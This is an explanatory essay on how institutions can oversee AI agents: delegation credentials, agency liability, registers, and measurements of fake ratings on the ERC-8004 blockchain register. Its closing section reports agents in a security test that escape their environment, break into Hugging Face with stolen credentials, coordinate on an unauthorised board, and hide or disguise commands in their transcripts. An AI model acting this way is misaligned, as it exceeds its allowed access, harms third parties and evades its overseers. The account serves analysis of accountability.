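# Institutional oversight of AI agents beyond technical identification

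## What a credential proves and what an overseeing institution needs

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions such as purchases or messages with little human intervention. It can send an order itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts one for a person to send. Older purchasing software could also send orders, but it followed steps that a programmer had written out, while an agent works out its own steps from a general instruction. The legal scholar Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, borrows an extreme example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an agent is told to turn 100,000 dollars into a million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would have to commission market research, sign contracts with suppliers and warehouses, set prices, and perhaps hire people. All of these acts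 have legal consequences, which must fall on somebody other than the agent because it has no legal personality, meaning the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name.

An agent's developer builds the underlying model, its provider offers the agent as a product, and its deployer puts the agent to use. One company may do all three. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The counterparty is the person, firm, platform or other agent it deals with.

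Engineers and standards bodies have done a good deal of work on technical identification, which means using technical means to tell which agent, or which key, performed an action. (A key is a secret number that its holder uses to sign digital messages.) Their main tool is the credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent that others can check, such as who issued it and what the agent may do. Oversight also requires someone with a duty to answer for the agent, an authority with the power to ask questions about it or stop it, and a way for injured parties to get compensation. How much of this good credentials already provide is disputed.

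### Five senses of knowing who an agent is

The word "identity" covers several things, and one can be present without the others. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry separate questions about identification, authentication, authorisation and audit. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Institutional recognition, the last row of the table below, belongs to law and administration and has no counterpart in the technical standards.

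| Term | Test |
|---|---|
| Identification | Can others tell this agent apart from every other agent? |
| Authentication | Can the agent prove that it is the one it claims to be? |
| Authorisation | Did someone entitled to permit this action permit it? |
| Attribution | Can an investigator link the action afterwards to a particular agent and to a person or organisation behind it? |
| Institutional recognition | Does an institution treat the agent as tied to a responsible person, subject to duties and open to sanction? |

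The responsible person is the human or legal entity that must answer for the agent's actions. A log may show which employee started an agent even if no rule makes that employee, or the employer, answerable for what the agent did next.

Many organisations cannot tell which of their agents took an action. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys, strings of characters that give whoever presents them access to a software service, and only 21.9 per cent treat agents as identities in their own right. When agents share a key, the log shows that the key was used but not which agent used it. NIST, in a post on the comments it received, also says that sharing credentials undermines accountability because nobody can then verify who is attempting the transaction.

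An order to "stop the agent" could refer to the trained model, the agent that someone configures from it, or the running process. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish these three, and point out that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

Booth and colleagues limit their first project to agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place for engineers to start, but it is also the easier half for oversight, since a firm that runs its own agents already knows whose they are. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence), still lists its status as soliciting comments.

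### A delegation credential, step by step

The January 2025 design by South and colleagues is useful to examine because it adds little to what people already use. It extends two common protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to data that another holds, as when a calendar reads a flight itinerary from an airline's site. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is, as when someone logs in to a shop with a Google account.

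The user first logs in to an OpenID Provider, the company that vouches for the user's identity, and registers the agent there. A vendor's software can do this in the background when the user creates the agent. The user then issues a delegation token, and the agent sets out with three signed documents:

- **The user's ID token.** The provider signs it, and it is the same as in an ordinary login.
- **The agent-ID token.** It holds information about the agent, from a bare identifier up to a full description of its capabilities and limits.
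- **The delegation token.** The user signs this one. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a document's contents), and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission lapses and where to check whether the user has revoked it. It can also give an address for logs.

A shop that receives an order from the agent first checks the user's signature on the delegation token. The signature would no longer match if the agent had changed its own limit from 500 to 5,000. The shop then confirms with the provider that the user's token is valid, that the agent's token is genuine, and that these are the two tokens the delegation token refers to. It also checks for expiry and revocation. Finally, it checks that the permission covers the order.

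The paper acknowledges that limits written in ordinary language can be misread and are open to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read. It therefore proposes having a language model translate the user's wishes into structured permissions for the user to review, though users can miss errors in a long list. Some limits also hold only if the counterparty's system applies them, and the principal does not control that system.

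The agent-ID token follows an earlier proposal. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session with one user, much as an aircraft's tail number refers to one particular Boeing 747. The ID would consist of an identifier and attributes: documentation of the system, safety certificates, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that had created this one or that it had created. In one of the paper's scenarios, the police use these related IDs to trace scam calls that an agent makes through many sub-agents, which run with different deployers. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police, perhaps with a warrant, follow the links from each instance to the one that created it until they reach the user.

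For such an ID to be trustworthy, the system must protect against attackers who alter it in transit, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Existing cryptography can deal with each of these attacks. The counterparty must also trust whoever wrote the ID, but Chan and colleagues set aside that problem and whether the attributes are accurate. They acknowledged that a user could lend an ID to somebody else, or run a model on a private machine where no deployer exists to issue one. A service could respond by refusing agents without IDs, but the paper recommended only limited experiments in which such agents kept their access, so IDs would have been voluntary.

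### An order for 5,000 euros

Suppose a small firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to 500 euros, and the agent orders goods for 5,000. The agent presents a valid credential stating the 500-euro limit.

If the supplier's system reads the limit, it rejects the order and nobody loses anything. Payment companies are building towards this kind of check. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a specific transaction, and mentions related schemes from Visa and from OpenAI with Stripe. The paper's own protocol checks both the single order and the running total before anything goes through, which matters here because ten orders of 500 euros also come to 5,000.

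Now suppose the supplier ships the goods. The credential still proves which account delegated the power, which agent's key signed the order, what the limit was, and that the order exceeded it. This is often more evidence than a firm with a human buyer could show a judge.

Whether the firm owes the money is a separate question, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out the common-law position. The firm gave the agent actual authority up to 500 euros. Above that, it may still have to pay if the agent had ostensible (or apparent) authority, meaning that the firm's own words or conduct led the supplier reasonably to believe that the agent could place such an order. A limit that the supplier could have read in the credential weakens the supplier's case for ostensible authority. That case would be much stronger if the firm had paid for three earlier orders above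 the limit without complaint.

The credential itself may also be wrong. For example, the owner may have meant to set a limit of 500, but the software wrote 5,000 and the supplier relied on that figure. Blycha and colleagues say they do not examine whether a credential that misstates the limit can create ostensible authority, and they call for further work. They are also promoting their own registration architecture, which gives them some interest in finding gaps. American law has a partial answer in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. South and colleagues explain that under the Act, if the parties agreed on a security procedure and one of them skipped it, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. So if the supplier had agreed to check spending limits and did not, the firm might not be bound by the mistaken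 limit. The rule does not help the firm if there was no such agreement.

A credential also does not show what caused an order. Somebody may have stolen the key, a web page may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have misread a quantity. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes any action signed with an agent's private key as carrying incorruptible proof, which is right about the key but not about the reason for the order. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

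The cause affects who should ultimately bear the loss, the firm or the company that sold it the agent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the agent's provider answer for actions outside the permitted scope, the platform for negligent authentication, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding warnings. This follows the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, though the paper notes that its economic model does not yield a unique rule. The chain of signatures leads to the small firm because it signed, but the party that could have prevented the order may be the provider, whose signature need not appear in the chain.

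The credential also provides no funds for payment, so if the firm is insolvent, the supplier has strong evidence of the debt but still goes unpaid. Nor does it give any outsider power over the agent. The firm can revoke the delegation and the supplier can decline further orders, but if the firm does nothing, the agent may keep ordering from other suppliers.

### Registration and legibility

Hadfield argues that states have usually dealt with unknown actors by requiring registration, which means that a person, company, property or type of product must be formally known to a government agency before it can legally take part in the life of a jurisdiction. She draws on the political scientist James Scott's idea of legibility, that a state can tax, regulate or judge only what it can see. For most of history states saw little, because knowledge of who farmed which field stayed in the village. The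 Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its population from the fourth century BCE. Land maps and records of births, marriages and deaths also helped states collect taxes. Medieval rulers chartered guilds and, later, trading companies, which kept lists of their members.

Modern registers serve different purposes. A company must file an address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers, so a person with a claim against it can sue without tracking down the shareholders. Each car has a vehicle identification number and is registered with a motor vehicle department. Doctors, lawyers and securities brokers must register to practise, which lets the state impose a penalty short of prison by striking them off. The United States also registers medical devices, pesticides and securities offerings. Hadfield found no American registration regime specifically for AI, though China had set up registers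 for algorithms and chatbots.

Until recently, AI agents hardly needed a separate way to identify the person responsible for them. OpenAI's Operator, an agent from early 2025, could not complete a purchase unless the user typed in a name and card details, so its design happened to tie every transaction to a responsible human. Agents that work alone for days lack that tie, and no law has replaced it. Hadfield calls the user the "glib answer" to the question of who is liable. The supplier, the injured stranger and the regulator may have no way to find out who the user is.

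A delegation credential supplies a name when an agent presents the credential. In the register Hadfield has in mind, however, entry is compulsory and counterparties have a legal duty to check the register, as employers must check that a recruit may work in the country. If counterparties do check, removing an agent from the register also works as an off switch. She accepts that private registers may develop, but they can govern only their own members and the parties to a transaction, which leaves out people harmed by an agent they never dealt with.

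The historical parallel is weak in places. A company does not exist until somebody registers it, and land cannot move, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can start an agent on a private machine without telling anyone. Legibility has also harmed people. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the Qin state used surnames to impose forced labour and conscription as well as taxes.

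Registration is easily confused with licensing, certification and liability rules, and proposals for agents often mix them. A register is an official or private record of agents, systems or their providers, with rules about who must enter, check and remove entries. It need not set any standard of quality. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before doing an activity, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure may need something like the occupational licences of human professionals, which would require special training. Certification is an independent body's statement that an agent or provider meets a standard. A liability rule determines who pays after harm occurs. It doesn't require registration or approval, but it does require a defendant whom the claimant can find and who has money. Driving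 involves all four: the number plate, the driving licence, the roadworthiness test, and the law on who pays for a crash.

Certification has a poor record in website privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without carrying out any checks. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because the seal was most useful to sites with something to hide.

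### The case that credentials are enough

Many people who build these systems would say that existing law already settles who is responsible and that only the evidence is missing. Contract, tort and agency law all apply to the people and companies behind agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that tying each agent to a human or an organisation is the only workable approach, since AI is not a legal subject and agency law attributes an agent's acts to its principal. When Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own statements, a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. The tribunal needed no register because the customer knew whose website it was. Credentials would let every counterparty know who is behind an agent in the same way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes how signatures let investigators trace an act through the chain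 of delegation to a human principal without settling whether "the same" agent persisted from one moment to the next. This link to a principal is sometimes called thin identity, to distinguish it from thick identity, which is the identity of an agent as a lasting unit of its own.

There is also a good practical argument against compulsory registration, which would burden small firms and expose their dealings to officials. No state keeps a register of purchasing clerks, even though they can also overspend. Market pressure might achieve the same coverage with less burden. Chan and colleagues point out that HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, became the norm without central enforcement, through pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations. If banks and large platforms turned away agents without credentials, most principals would obtain credentials for their agents.

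This argument seems largely right for the order of 5,000 euros, because the supplier chose to deal with the firm, could check the limit before shipping, and can sue if the firm has money and a known address. Other cases may lack these conditions. In the design by South and colleagues, the identity behind a delegation may be no more than an email account, which is not enough to recover damages. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer system will present either no credential or a stolen one. If the credential is stolen, as Chan and colleagues warned, the evidence may point at an innocent user who lacks the expertise to contest it. The argument also addresses only what happens after the harm, and a lawsuit over past damage does not stop an agent that is still running.

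### Six questions for the cases

Blycha and colleagues list six legal questions that someone must be able to answer for every act of an agent: for whom it acts, with what authority, whether that person has legal capacity, which rights and obligations follow, whether anyone can enforce them, and who is liable. Their list suits a dispute between two private parties. They give less attention to regulators, counterparties' duties to check, and the privacy of the people behind agents. The working list below draws on theirs and the other literature above, but none of these works presents it in this form.

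1. **Who is responsible?** The answer has to be a human or legal entity that must answer for the agent, including when it exceeds its instructions. This is harder than it looks. Hadfield and Koh observe that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that a principal's liability ordinarily stops at the agent's actual or apparent authority.

2. **Which duties apply?** A name in a record creates no obligation to test an agent, supervise it, keep logs or report accidents. Some rule has to impose these, on the developer, the provider, the deployer or the principal.

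3. **Who may demand information?** Chan and colleagues, in the *Infrastructure* paper, stress that linking an agent to a person does not require publishing the link. A trusted intermediary could hold it, much as internet providers hold customer records that they may share in a criminal investigation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) goes further and would show the identity to no business at all, only to a lawful authority acting under due process. That protects users, and it leaves an injured supplier dependent on the authority's willingness to act.

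4. **Who must check an agent's status?** A revoked credential or a cancelled entry has no effect on a counterparty that never looks it up.

5. **What can an authority suspend or seize?** The object might be a key, a register entry, a licence, access to a platform or to computing power, or money. An authority that can cancel only the record may leave the agent running.

6. **How do the injured get redress?** They need a defendant within reach of a court, proof of what happened, and assets to collect from. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a surety bond, which is money or a guarantee that a party sets aside in advance to pay those it harms.

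## ERC-8004, a blockchain register of agents that no authority oversees

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain. Anyone can register an agent without official approval. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed the standard in August 2025 (*ERC-8004*, 2025) so that agents from different organisations could find each other and decide whether to do business without any earlier relationship. It is still a draft, but the first registers went into use on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets held more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

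### Registering, rating and transferring an agent

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. Anyone can read it and, for a small fee, add an entry, but nobody can erase an old one unnoticed. People appear on it as addresses, or wallets, and whoever holds an address's secret key controls it. People can open a wallet without giving a name, and one person can open thousands. The ledger also holds smart contracts, which are programs that run when somebody sends them a request. Some contracts keep track of tokens, which are numbered items recorded as belonging to a particular wallet.

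ERC-8004 describes three smart contracts: an Identity Registry, a Reputation Registry and a Validation Registry. Each blockchain that adopts the standard has its own set. To register a translation agent, for example, a developer sends a request to the Identity Registry, which creates a token, gives it the next free number and records her wallet as the owner. The token carries a link to a registration file, which is usually stored off the blockchain, for instance on an ordinary web server. The file gives the agent's name, a description, and its endpoints, the addresses where other software can reach it. She can register the agent first and add the link later. The register also lists a wallet for payments to the agent, initially her own.

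A customer rates the agent by sending a number to the Reputation Registry, along with up to two labels such as "uptime" or "quality". The chain stores the number and the labels. The customer can give more detail in a separate file, including proof of payment, but the contract neither requires nor checks this evidence. Customers can revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the owner's authorised operators. An earlier draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, required the agent to sign an authorisation before a customer could rate it and limited scores to a range of 0 to 100. The contracts now in use have neither rule.

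The Validation Registry is meant for third-party checks. The agent's owner asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result. A validator might run the job again with its own money at stake, or supply a cryptographic proof that a certain program produced the output. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no Validation Registry in operation on the three blockchains it studied.

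If the developer sells the agent, she transfers the token to the buyer's wallet. The number, the link and the past ratings stay with the token. The register clears only the payment wallet's address, and the buyer must prove control of a new wallet before listing it. The developer can transfer the token without handing over the model or the server behind the agent.

### Mostly empty entries

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. They also fetched the linked files, measured the fees, and looked for payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests in digital dollars. The last row of the table shows their median fee multiplied by 1,000.

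| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
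| Median fee for one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Fees for 1,000 ratings | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that named a service. The study's abstract calls these endpoints "live", but the test was whether the file declared a service, not whether anything responded at the listed address, so the number of working services is probably lower. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83 per cent had valid files, but hardly any of those files offered a way to use the agent.

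Ownership looks very concentrated on Ethereum and Base, partly because platforms register agents in bulk and then hand them to customers. A wallet associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Ownership is spread more evenly across wallets on BNB Smart Chain, but this may not mean there are more owners, because one person can hold many wallets. Two templates account for 85 per cent of the agents there that have a usable description.

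Later counts found many more entries but little more evidence of use. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but 2 per cent of the ratings, while Base had about 10 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the ratings. Their totals for Ethereum and Base are lower than those from May because they used a different data source, so growth cannot be reliably calculated from the two studies. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers only Ethereum, OB-David classed about 95 per cent of agents as inactive up to 9 June. One reader replied that agents may do much of their work off the chain, which such a count would miss. OB-David largely agreed, and added that high fees may make Ethereum unrepresentative.

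### What a rating is worth

To look for fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. If one wallet had funded several reviewers, directly or through other wallets, they flagged the whole group. A shared funder may indicate coordination but doesn't prove it, since strangers who withdrew their first coins from the same exchange could also have one. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain rests on only 76 reviewers, of whom the method flagged about 45.

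The behaviour of some groups is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a single contract, and each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, roughly three quarters of the chain's total. Depending on the chain, between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never sent any agent a payment of the type that x402 uses.

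The simplest way to summarize an agent's ratings is to average them, but a single reviewer can move that average to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero, and the contract accepts far larger numbers.

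Capping ratings at 100 stops this attack but still allows a slower one. Raising the average of an agent's *n* existing ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. For example, an agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten perfect ratings to reach 90. The median agent on each of the three chains needed only one, so crossing that threshold typically cost the fee for one rating.

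A thousand false ratings would cost 55 dollars on Ethereum and less than 5 dollars on either of the other chains, plus a little to fund the wallets. There is not yet much to gain from them. Agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents, and the study does not show that false ratings caused anyone a loss. But if buyers start sending larger sums to highly rated agents, the fee for a rating will not rise with those sums.

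### The register and the six questions

Of the six questions at the end of the previous section, the register comes closest to answering who may demand information. Anyone may, because the entries, ratings and transfers are public. But the register does not hold the name of the person behind a wallet, so it cannot be obtained there.

For the same reason, the register does not identify a responsible person. The recorded wallet may not belong to the operator. According to Brickken's *x402 agent transfer ownership*, in one of its service modes the company is by default the on-chain owner of the identities it registers for customers, until they ask to take custody. A supplier left with an unpaid order for 5,000 euros might find the purchasing agent's number, ratings and wallet, and still not know whom to sue.

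The standard does not require owners to test or supervise their agents, keep logs or report accidents. It also does not require counterparties to consult the register. The register holds no money to compensate people harmed by an agent.

The register also gives an authority nothing to suspend. This is deliberate, since Ethereum describes the agent's identifier as "censorship-resistant". The vendor RNWY reports that the deployed contracts are upgradeable, which normally means that whoever holds a particular key can replace their code. The key holder might therefore be able to intervene, but would have no legal mandate to do so and no procedure for handling complaints. A court that had identified an owner could order that person to give up the token, but the agent's server would keep running and other software could still reach it at its ordinary web address.

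### Discarding and selling an identity

If the translation agent collects bad ratings, its developer can pay one fee to register it again, with the same model and server, under a new number and with a blank record. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, call this identity shedding and compare it to the use of shell companies. The agent keeps what it has learned and earned, while its operator drops the reputation, liabilities and sanctions attached to the old identity. The developer is still legally responsible for any liabilities she already had, but a claimant has to find her first, and the new entry need not mention the old one.

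Selling an identity creates the opposite problem. Someone can buy a token with two years of good ratings and change its link to point to a worse agent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed wallets within about two weeks of launch. Most of those transfers took place in the first day and a half, when the agents had had hardly any time to earn a reputation, so they look more like platforms distributing new identities than like a trade in good names. There is also little reason to buy a good record while 1,000 false ratings cost 2.70 dollars, though the trade would become more attractive if the ratings were made reliable.

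Chaffer and colleagues argue that identities should be non-transferable, or "soulbound". An agent's credentials, mandate and history would then stay with one lasting identity. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* is already a working version. It adds a layer on top of ERC-8004 that gives an agent a single identity across several blockchains, and its contract rejects every attempt to transfer the identity token. Penalties stay on the record even if the owner unlinks the chain where the agent incurred them.

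This blocks the open sale of a token, but the owner can still transfer control by selling the secret key or the company that holds it. Buying the key is risky because the seller might keep a copy, but someone who buys the company can replace the people who control the wallet. Another draft standard published by Ethereum, ERC-8217, ties an agent's registration to some other token, such as a digital character. When the character is sold, control of the agent passes to the buyer, but the ownership record in ERC-8004 does not change. This arrangement could get around a ban that applied only to the agent's own token.

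A ban on transfer does even less about discarded identities, because the operator of a disgraced agent can abandon its token and register a new one. TAP counters this by giving new agents low scores. Its scale runs to 10,000, of which quality supplies up to 7,000 points. The formula halves the quality points of an agent with one rating and counts them in full from 1,024 ratings. It then adds 500 points for each chain on which the agent has ratings, up to 2,000. One perfect rating on a single chain therefore yields 4,000 points, which is below 7,000, TAP's example of a sensible threshold for an investment vault choosing which agents to accept. Another 1,023 perfect ratings would raise the score to 7,500 and cost about 2.76 dollars at the median fee on Base. The defence therefore works only if the authorised reporters who pass ratings to TAP filter out the false ones.

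The ban also prevents owners from selling an identity or delegating it by transfer, a drawback noted in TAP's documentation. A firm that sold its translation business would have to abandon the agent's record along with any good reputation, and platforms could no longer register agents first and hand them over later. A milder rule would allow the token to be transferred but start a new rating average at each change of owner. ERC-8004 already clears the payment wallet on transfer and could treat ratings similarly, though the rule would miss hidden sales.

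Besides non-transferability, Chaffer and colleagues want the identity to lead to an accountable principal, and they want environments where agents can do serious damage to admit only agents that have such an identity. These two conditions matter more than non-transferability. If a register showed that the same person stood behind the old agent and the new one, it could carry the bad record across, whether or not tokens were transferable. But somebody has to verify people and turn unregistered agents away, and ERC-8004 has nobody to do either. Another draft, ERC-8226, offers a partial remedy, which its developers describe in the discussion thread for ERC-8004. A verified principal grants an agent limited authority, with an expiry date and a financial cap, and the contracts that manage regulated assets check this mandate before they carry out a transfer. It would cover only assets whose issuers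 adopt it.

### Can open registers build trust without an authority?

Defenders of ERC-8004 can fairly say that the measurements test something the standard never guaranteed. Ethereum warns in the specification that false identities can inflate an agent's reputation. The standard makes the signals public in a common format so that competing services can decide which reviewers to believe, much as rating agencies and auditors do. The level of trust is supposed to rise with the value at risk, so a medical diagnosis would require more than a pizza order. According to CryptoSlate, Ethereum's official account described the aim as letting AI services "interoperate without gatekeepers". A small developer in a country with weak institutions can enter the register on the same terms as a large company, and no platform can delete her record to protect its own products.

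The public ledger also made the fraud visible, because Xiong and colleagues could use it to trace the money behind thousands of reviewers. Outsiders cannot do this with the reviews on a private shopping site. The researchers propose repairs that need no government: fixed scales for each label, medians instead of averages, a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose, and a limit on the influence of any group of wallets with a common funder. A contributor to another part of the *ERC-8004* discussion proposes that agents put up collateral when they register, which would make it expensive to discard an identity. All of these measures are feasible, but at the time of the study, the services that were supposed to vet reviewers did not yet exist.

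Validation is the stronger half of the defence because it does not depend on opinion. In the same forum, under the title *ERC-8004*, the developers of AgentChain describe how their service settles disputes about computing work. The customer places the payment in escrow, and the worker locks up collateral and returns a result. Anyone may challenge the result within a set period. The two sides then narrow their disagreement, round by round, to one step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. The contract checks that step without a judge, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner.

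Such a procedure works when a job has one correct output that a machine can recompute. It can show that an agent ran the agreed program, but it cannot settle disputes that depend on facts outside the computation, such as whether a principal authorised an order for 5,000 euros, whether the goods arrived, or whether a translation was good enough.

Zhang and colleagues instead try to limit what a deceived buyer can lose. In AgentValve, participants state how much they are willing to risk on each other, and a payment goes through only along a path of these commitments with enough unused capacity. If honest participants have extended two commitments of 10 dollars each to a fraudster's circle, the fraudster can put at most 20 dollars of their money at risk at any one time, however many false identities the circle contains. The limit held in tests with 10,000 false identities. Somebody must choose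 the trusted participants that the system needs at the start. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues measured on Base averaged about 5.5 cents, so for purchases that small the protection could cost as much as the purchase.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defends blockchain registers more modestly, and his view seems closer to the evidence. He writes that they can help with particular problems of identity, payment and record-keeping, while the legal principal remains a human or an institution that must answer for the agent. He expects most early experiments to take place in decentralised finance, where software can already trade through a wallet. In regulated finance, an agent cannot act as a counterparty until somebody opens an account and passes identity and money-laundering checks.

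Reputation can replace some oversight where purchases are small, customers return, and a bad reputation is hard to shed. It does little for people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as someone whose data it leaked. At present such a person can post a bad rating, though false ratings reduce its value. Xiong and colleagues propose accepting only ratings that refer to a verified payment or task. This would shut out many of the false reviewers, but also people harmed by an agent they never paid or gave a task.

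## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had not chosen to deal with these agents, so it had no occasion to check their ratings or ask who had sent them. The agents used credentials that belonged to other people.

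The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw and build an attack that uses it. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and others on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. Agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of information about the test. OpenAI describes these actions as unintended.

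### From the first alert to the public disclosure

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to agents taking ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and revoke the agents' credentials. |
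| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it detected "earlier this week", without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
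| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to another ExploitGym run. They see no connection with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI begins shutting down the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face came about ten days after the intrusion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. For part of that time, OpenAI knew about the attack but asked about it only as a possible victim.

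On 26 August, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their own account of what the agents had done. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The investigation found that roughly 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some did so after recognising that it lay outside their assigned task.

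One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often divided the work and passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent. That complicates the tracing scheme of Chan, Kolt and colleagues, which follows each agent back to the one that created it, because the coordinating agent had not created the others and no person had authorised it to direct them. All 700 agents could be traced to OpenAI because it had started them and was running them. A chain of signed delegations would not have recorded the orders they gave each other.

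### Linking the agents to OpenAI

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis indicated that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack but did not establish which model they ran on. Hugging Face thought it might be a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight model without restrictions.

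Three pieces of evidence linked the breach to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

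Hugging Face therefore had a hostname with OpenAI's name in it, but a hostname is weak evidence by itself because attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines. These agents also sent some requests through another company's application and stored files in a stranger's account. One agent found 14 exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and posted them on the message board for others. An investigator who relied on the credentials alone would have traced the attack to those users, who had nothing to do with it.

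OpenAI's own records were better but had gaps. Until early July its agents shared one credential for an internal service, so OpenAI could not use the credential to tell them apart. Agents also researched how to alter or delete the transcripts of their work. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents made some commands look like different ones, though only on a small scale.

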